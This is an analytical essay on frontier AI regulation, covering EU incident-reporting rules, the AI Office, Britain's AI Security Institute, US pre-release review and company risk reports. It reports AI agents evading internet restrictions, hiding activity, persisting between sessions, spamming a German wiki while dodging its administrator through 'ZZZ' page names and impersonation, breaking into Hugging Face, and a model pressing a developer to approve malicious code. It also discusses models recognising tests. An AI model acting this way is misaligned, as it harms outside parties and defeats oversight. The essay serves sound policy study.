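The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a framework much like the one SB 53 requires and gives it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it also sends the office a report with its risk assessment, its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer doesn't need the office's approval before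 release, so the office has less power than the FDA.

The Code also puts numbers on "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
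| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The theft of a model's weights must therefore be reported even if nobody has been harmed, which is not the case in California. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked their agents to Hugging Face, the first report was due by 25 July.

The developer then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause and include any related patterns found through monitoring, such as near misses. For the Hugging Face break-in, that would probably include the warnings of May and June. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so the public may never see these reports.

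The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It lists none of the large Chinese developers. Meta has not signed any part of the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far.

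A company that declines to sign the Code of Practice must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government's accusation that the Commission is forcing American companies to sign seems exaggerated, since Meta refused, but the advantages of signing do make the Code less voluntary than it sounds.

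### The AI Office's powers and staff

Like the rule on data summaries, these duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Until then, it could get access to a model only if the developer agreed. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

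Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, interview staff, evaluate models and order corrective measures. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a corrective measure or supplies incomplete information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for a missing data summary.

For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3 percent limit is the higher one. A company with turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose it could save €50 million by hiding a failed safety test, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. If the Commission imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €60 million, which is more than the company would save. Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation with the same chance of discovery would be $100,000.

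Experts disagree about whether the office can also take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it can't, and that fines are "the height" of its powers. But the journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab warns that a developer could say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

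The office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If it watched six developers for each of the four systemic risks, it would have one and a half people for each combination. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The Commission has since announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The whole office had about 125 by October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

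People outside the office can help it find violations, but only some have a formal way to do so. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. If AI agents overran someone's website, the owner could not use the tool to complain that the developer had broken Article 55.

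In its first formal requests in August, the office asked leading developers how they protect their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. At a summit in Dublin in October, Commissioner Virkkunen described requests on the same topics, which may be the August requests or a further round. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests she described to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

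Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the law has already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that information was any better than the documents the office had found inadequate.

### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act is product legislation, and most of its duties begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Taken alone, these provisions suggest that the Act leaves developers free to use a model as they choose until they release it.

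Under the AI Act, a model can count as placed on the market even if its developer does not sell it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a developer builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

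Article 55 probably applies if a developer gives its engineers a coding assistant that runs on an unreleased frontier model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and narrowly interprets a separate exemption for models developed solely for scientific research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

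The harder case is a model that the developer is still testing. Suppose models at different stages each break into another company's systems.

| The model | Does Article 55 apply? |
|---|---|
| On sale to customers | Yes |
| Unreleased, but staff use it for their daily work | Probably |
| Unreleased and only under test | Disputed |

The testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so it arguably doesn't apply to an incident involving Hugging Face's live servers. But a developer could reply that it never planned a real-world test and that its agents escaped from an artificial one. If a court accepted this, the Act would impose duties on a company that deliberately tested a model on live systems, but not on one that lost control of its model. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that result. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk,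 argues that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still under test.

The Commission has not cleared this up. It told MLex that internal use, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Regnier later said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

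These answers can lead to different results. If a model under test in California broke into a Canadian university, the answer that covers a model's whole life would make the developer responsible to Brussels. Regnier's answer might not, because the attack did not affect the EU market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said case-by-case assessment did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption is as broad as some fear.

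Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require developers to report future ones. An exemption for models not yet on the market could create this gap. It fits the Hugging Face incident poorly because one of the models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

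OpenAI did file a formal report on the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, nevertheless complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission had known slightly earlier, but a confidential report to a regulator doesn't reach legislators or the other companies that the same agents might attack.

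### The German wiki

The Hugging Face break-in was recognisable as a cyberattack. OpenAI's agents had already spent weeks on a German website, and their activity there fits the law's categories less well.

DseWiki is a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old and had been edited about ten times in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. On 11 May 2026, AI agents began to write on it. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they had found a way round the restriction. Some had to answer web-search questions under a time limit, so they left answers on the wiki for other agents to use. They also shared techniques for getting past their restrictions, hiding their activity and staying in touch after a session ended.

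EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* says the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Other reports put the total as high as 18,000 posts. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses.

The site's administrator took the pages for spam and spent five days in June trying to remove them. The administrator deleted about 100 a day while the agents created about 400, so the wiki gained roughly 1,500 pages during the clean-up. When the agents worked out that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they gave new pages names beginning with "ZZZ". Nine times, the agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own links and the administrator restored it. According to NDTV's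 *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*, some agents posed as the administrator by swapping one letter of the username for a Cyrillic lookalike. Most of the activity stopped abruptly on 22 June.

Independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of agents communicating in public. They published their findings on 4 September, almost four months after the first edits. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* summarises Reuters' reporting that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating. The next day, it acknowledged the incident, described it as misalignment and said it was "past time" for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events.

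Other volunteers soon found more activity, and Fortune (2026) reported it on 12 further websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Another group of researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

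On 7 September, Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. CNA, in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, took him to mean a report about the German wiki. He warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about remedies, but would not say when this one had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the one involving the German wiki. Regnier's quoted words don't specify which incident the report covered, which might explain the contradiction. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

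Even if OpenAI reported the wiki, the report may have come far too late. Nobody outside the company knows exactly when it found out. If it knew by 22 June, when the edits stopped, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The AI Office could have learned before the attack, from a prompt report, that OpenAI's agents were getting past their internet restrictions and coordinating with one another. The office had no power to fine OpenAI at that point, but it could have pressed the company for an explanation.

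OpenAI can argue that no deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik thinks the agents' behaviour amounted to hacking, which would support applying the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI disagrees. As with California's law, the problem is that an early warning usually looks minor until something worse follows.

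OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September and disclosed further cases with it. This is an improvement, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### Who writes the details

Much of the argument about the wiki concerns details that no elected legislator wrote. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay", but the Code's 13 experts set the deadlines. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that Rost criticises, which apply to high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. A company that follows an official European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard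 covers. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute until such a standard exists.

Technical choices of this kind can determine how much risk the public bears. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing but doesn't say how much. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with a weapon in one of every 1,000 attempts. If a standard required 50 attempts, testers would find the problem about 5 percent of the time. If it required 5,000, they would find it more than 99 percent of the time. The larger test costs a hundred times as much to run, so whoever picks the number is weighing public safety against developers' costs.

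This is why critics such as Rost see a loss of democratic control. Voters can't remove the members of a standards committee, and large companies can spare staff to sit on one more easily than charities or trade unions can. People who dislike a committee's decision may struggle even to find out who argued for it.

The defence is that a parliament could not do this work. Drafting of the AI Act began before ChatGPT existed, and if legislators had set a required number of test attempts then, that number would now be badly out of date. Experts can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. Elected governments also keep some control, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to confirm that the Code was adequate.

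This is a good reason to let experts choose testing methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide which incidents count. Deciding whether a developer should report an escape that did no damage doesn't require engineering expertise. Legislators could have settled that in a sentence and left the form of the report to others.

Late standards can also delay the law that depends on them. The European Commission gave the late standards as one reason for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones most duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026, which already includes the amendments. The amendments did not postpone enforcement of Article 55, so the EU is now enforcing duties for frontier models before most of those for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring.

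The EU has shelved planned liability rules that would have made it easier for people to hold AI providers responsible for harm. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans unprotected during the research and testing phase, which is when OpenAI's agents took over the wiki.

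## Government testing of frontier models

Britain began testing frontier models through a body it set up in November 2023, well before the EU's AI Office gained the power to do so. Unlike reporting rules, government testing lets the overseer produce its own evidence. When a developer reports its results, it has usually chosen the tests, decided how hard to push the model and judged what the results mean. A government tester makes those choices itself and loses no sales if the model does badly, but it still needs someone to give it access to the model.

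### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it to signal a focus on crime and national security. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, testing their abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. It also tests safeguards, and every system it had tested by the end of 2025 could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

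Some developers give AISI a lot of access. It has tested models before release and with their safeguards switched off, which reveals abilities that a public version would refuse to use. AISI has also simulated AI safety research inside a company to see whether a model would sabotage the work, and Anthropic supplied early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for these tests. California's law covers the same risk only through the developer's own summary.

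AISI's testing depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model or to stop a release. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that its access depends on Washington as well as on the companies.

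Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that Britain could lose access to the leading models altogether if a law forced developers to accept tests, since those models come from the United States and China. He was responding to a suggestion by the head of MI6 that developers must allow independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His worry is reasonable after September. But the EU has given its AI Office the power to demand models, and the big American developers still do business there. Britain is a smaller market and may be less able to insist. For now, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

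Voluntary cooperation also falls short on companies' internal use of their models, which outsiders know least about. On 30 November, AISI warned Burnham in a published letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. Inc. Russia reports that the letter drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Many of the letter's figures rest on the developers' own estimates, so even a government tester relies largely on disclosures to learn about internal use. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards.

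### What a clean result can prove

A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. AISI tests hacking on two simulated networks, and no model had got through the one called Cooling Tower until May 2026. That month, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic had announced the model only a month earlier, so an official who took the earlier results to mean that Mythos couldn't do it would have been wrong within weeks.

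Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. AISI capped one set of hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task, but it has used up to 100 million in experiments and expects models to do better with more tokens. A well-funded attacker might therefore get a model to complete tasks it failed in testing.

Tests of a model's tendencies, meaning what it does without being asked, have the same limitation. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to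 press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The incident suggests that a government tester can also lose control of a model. AISI published a report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default.

Nine out of 43 runs is 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent, but the tendency clearly exists. If the true rate had been 1 percent, there would have been about a 65 percent chance of seeing no cases in 43 runs (0.99^43 ≈ 0.65), and AISI might then have concluded that the model was safe to test this way.

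Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

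If a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and after 3,000 such runs it is probably below 0.1 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, a model that handles ten million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the test tasks represent real use. A thousand runs of one scenario are poor evidence about a different one. It further assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is hard to take for granted when a model can recognise a test.

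### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, is the main source of what Rost calls adversarial opacity. Researchers count different things when they measure evaluation awareness, so their figures can look contradictory.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well frontier models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine models transcripts from a collection of 1,000 and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

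Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors. They also found a flaw in such studies, which is that models judge conversations partly by which AI model took part. This explained 11 percent of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations. The scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do this may seldom consider whether it is being tested unless prompted.

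In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model in 96 percent of runs considered, unprompted, whether it was under evaluation. This is AISI's latest figure, from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It applies to a single test, and considering whether it was under evaluation doesn't mean the model concluded that it was.

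Anthropic reports a much lower figure for the same model, 43 percent, because it used different tests and a stricter definition. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored the transcript from one to ten. A score of six or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that three earlier Claude models scored that high in 32 to 36 percent of transcripts. OpenAI's models also seem to be becoming more aware of evaluations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

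These rates can make a clean test result much weaker evidence. If testers see no failures in 1,000 runs but discard the share r in which the model suspected a test, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 ÷ 1,000 to 3 ÷ (1,000 × (1 − r)).

| Share of runs ignored | Runs that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | about 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | about 7.5% |

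At 96 percent, the testers would need 25,000 clean runs to get back to a limit of 0.3 percent.

The bottom row is a worst case because it treats 960 runs as worthless. A model may consider whether it is in a test and conclude that it isn't. Even a firm conclusion that it is in a test may not change its behaviour. The 43 percent row is arguably closer to the right calculation, since it leaves out only runs in which the suspicion seems to have affected a choice. But even the worst case could be too optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it, so some of the 40 remaining runs may also need to be excluded.

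### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

The common fear is that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The evidence is more mixed than that.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models, all much smaller than frontier ones. In one experiment, 35 of these models received harmful requests with different introductions. They complied with 18 percent of the plain requests, 13 percent of those with a warning that a grader would assess the answer, and 12 percent of those with a statement that the situation was real. Both introductions therefore made the models more careful, by about the same amount. Across the whole study, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant. It linked a model's skill at spotting tests with how far the wording around a request swayed it.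 Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's models that reasoned most about how a test worked obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company's experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for partly explains the difference. Models that did better on OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should report which kinds of suspicion a model expresses, because different kinds go with different behaviour.

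A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. AISI reran its July exercise in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the targets in July were real people and the model's mistaken belief did not protect them.

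Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested. Which explanation is right is the most important question for the next release, and the two organisations can't settle it even though they know far more about these models than anyone who relies on a system card.

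### Realistic tests, real use and internal states

One response is to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another AI model simulates what the tools would return. Inconsistencies in the results can still reveal the test, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This method is also harder for a government tester, which doesn't have millions of users whose conversations it could use.

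OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, with each attempt adjusted based on the last. This should find more failures than a fixed list of tests would, but as with any test, finding no failures does not prove that there are none.

Another response is to rely more on what happens after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should move towards releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and reviewing their authorisation repeatedly. It notes that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, where testers most need trustworthy results.

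Monitoring a model after release gives better evidence than testing of how it behaves in real use, but people may get hurt while the evidence accumulates. Rare failures can take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. The records also belong to the developer. Unless the law gave it direct access, a government that relied on them would again be judging a company by information the company chose to collect and share.

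Researchers can also try to read a model's internal states, the patterns of activity inside its network. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts so heavily that models could do no better than guess whether a prompt resembled a test, but the researchers could still detect this from the internal states of two small models. This might let testers find runs in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. But it requires access to internal states, which outsiders don't normally have for the leading commercial models.

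Anthropic does have that access to its own models, and its 43 percent figure came partly from such readings. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such readings may be good enough to cast doubt on a clean test result, but a regulator shouldn't treat a lack of findings as grounds for approving a model.

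### Pre-release access in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a federal process for reviewing frontier models. Under the order, the government asks companies to submit unreleased models up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A draft had set the period at 90 days. The order disclaims any "mandatory licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, according to Lawfare.

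Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but the finding that apparently prompted the shutdown came from another company.

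Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so the public could not judge which side was right.

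Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private. A hospital considering Fable 5 that week could learn that the government had thought it too dangerous for foreigners to use and had changed its mind, but not which tests, if any, the model had since passed.

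The shutdown also made testing less voluntary for other developers, who had seen a rival lose its best products in one evening and now had a strong reason to hand over their next models early. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress also describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Unlike the FDA's system, it has no published standard for developers to meet. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned in June that the benchmarks used to decide whether a model is covered would be classified and might never become public. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

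The government has since kept the framework secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed things that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question directly concerned Britain, which had gone 17 days without access. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

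Unlike AISI, the American government can therefore credibly threaten to keep a model off the market. It can also learn about new models before anyone else outside the company. But customers, researchers and state regulators learn almost nothing from its reviews. If officials pass a dangerous model, or block a safe one because a company has annoyed them, outsiders will struggle to find out.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A published hacking benchmark could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish the level of computation or ability that triggers a review, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed. With a public threshold, a developer would know whether to expect a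 review, and outsiders could ask why a model above the threshold had not had one.

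## Company risk reports and their outside reviewers

The American government does not publish its findings about frontier models, so the public still learns about them mostly from the companies that build them. Some companies publish long reports on their models' risks and invite outsiders to check the reports. Rost gave voluntary arrangements the worst grades in the sample, largely because of self-referential opacity, meaning that the companies set the standards and judge the results. An invited reviewer can reduce that problem, but METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggests that the company still controls how much everyone else can check.

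### From pledges to risk reports

In July 2023, seven American companies agreed to the safeguards set out in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Some of the pledges called for outside oversight of commercial AI systems, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

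At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. According to METR, companies with published frameworks by February 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42. SB 53 has since made frameworks compulsory for large developers in California, but companies still write and revise their own.

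Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first of its kind. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. In the original version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would define the abilities that would put a model at level 4 and the tests to warn that a model was getting close. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because the model might help novices build biological weapons. By then the policy gave only general thresholds for level 4, without the detailed warning tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

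Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had changed the levels into sets of increasingly strict safeguards, which the company no longer had to define in advance. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can abandon it without public scrutiny. The change was missing from Anthropic's main list of revisions but appeared in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

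It's reasonable to revise tests designed for models that didn't exist yet. But the original promise was useful because it would have set the next standard before the company had a finished model it wanted to sell.

Anthropic has also gone beyond its early promises by producing risk reports. A framework describes what a company will do about risk, whereas a risk report assesses how dangerous the company's current models are, including those it uses only in-house. Anthropic piloted the idea in summer 2025 with a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed that report. Broader reports followed in February and August 2026.

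### The August report and METR's findings

These reports cover the risk that AI will speed up AI research, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In May 2026, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

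The 186-page August report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

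Anthropic admitted that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. But thezvi assumed that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

METR could test that assumption because its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published two documents. The first reviewed the August report's section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

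The second document was METR's own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Several estimates of the speed-up were available.

| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Benchmark scores, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
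| Staff polls on their own productivity | About 12 times |

The first three compare Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's progress. The benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they could exaggerate improvement at messier work.

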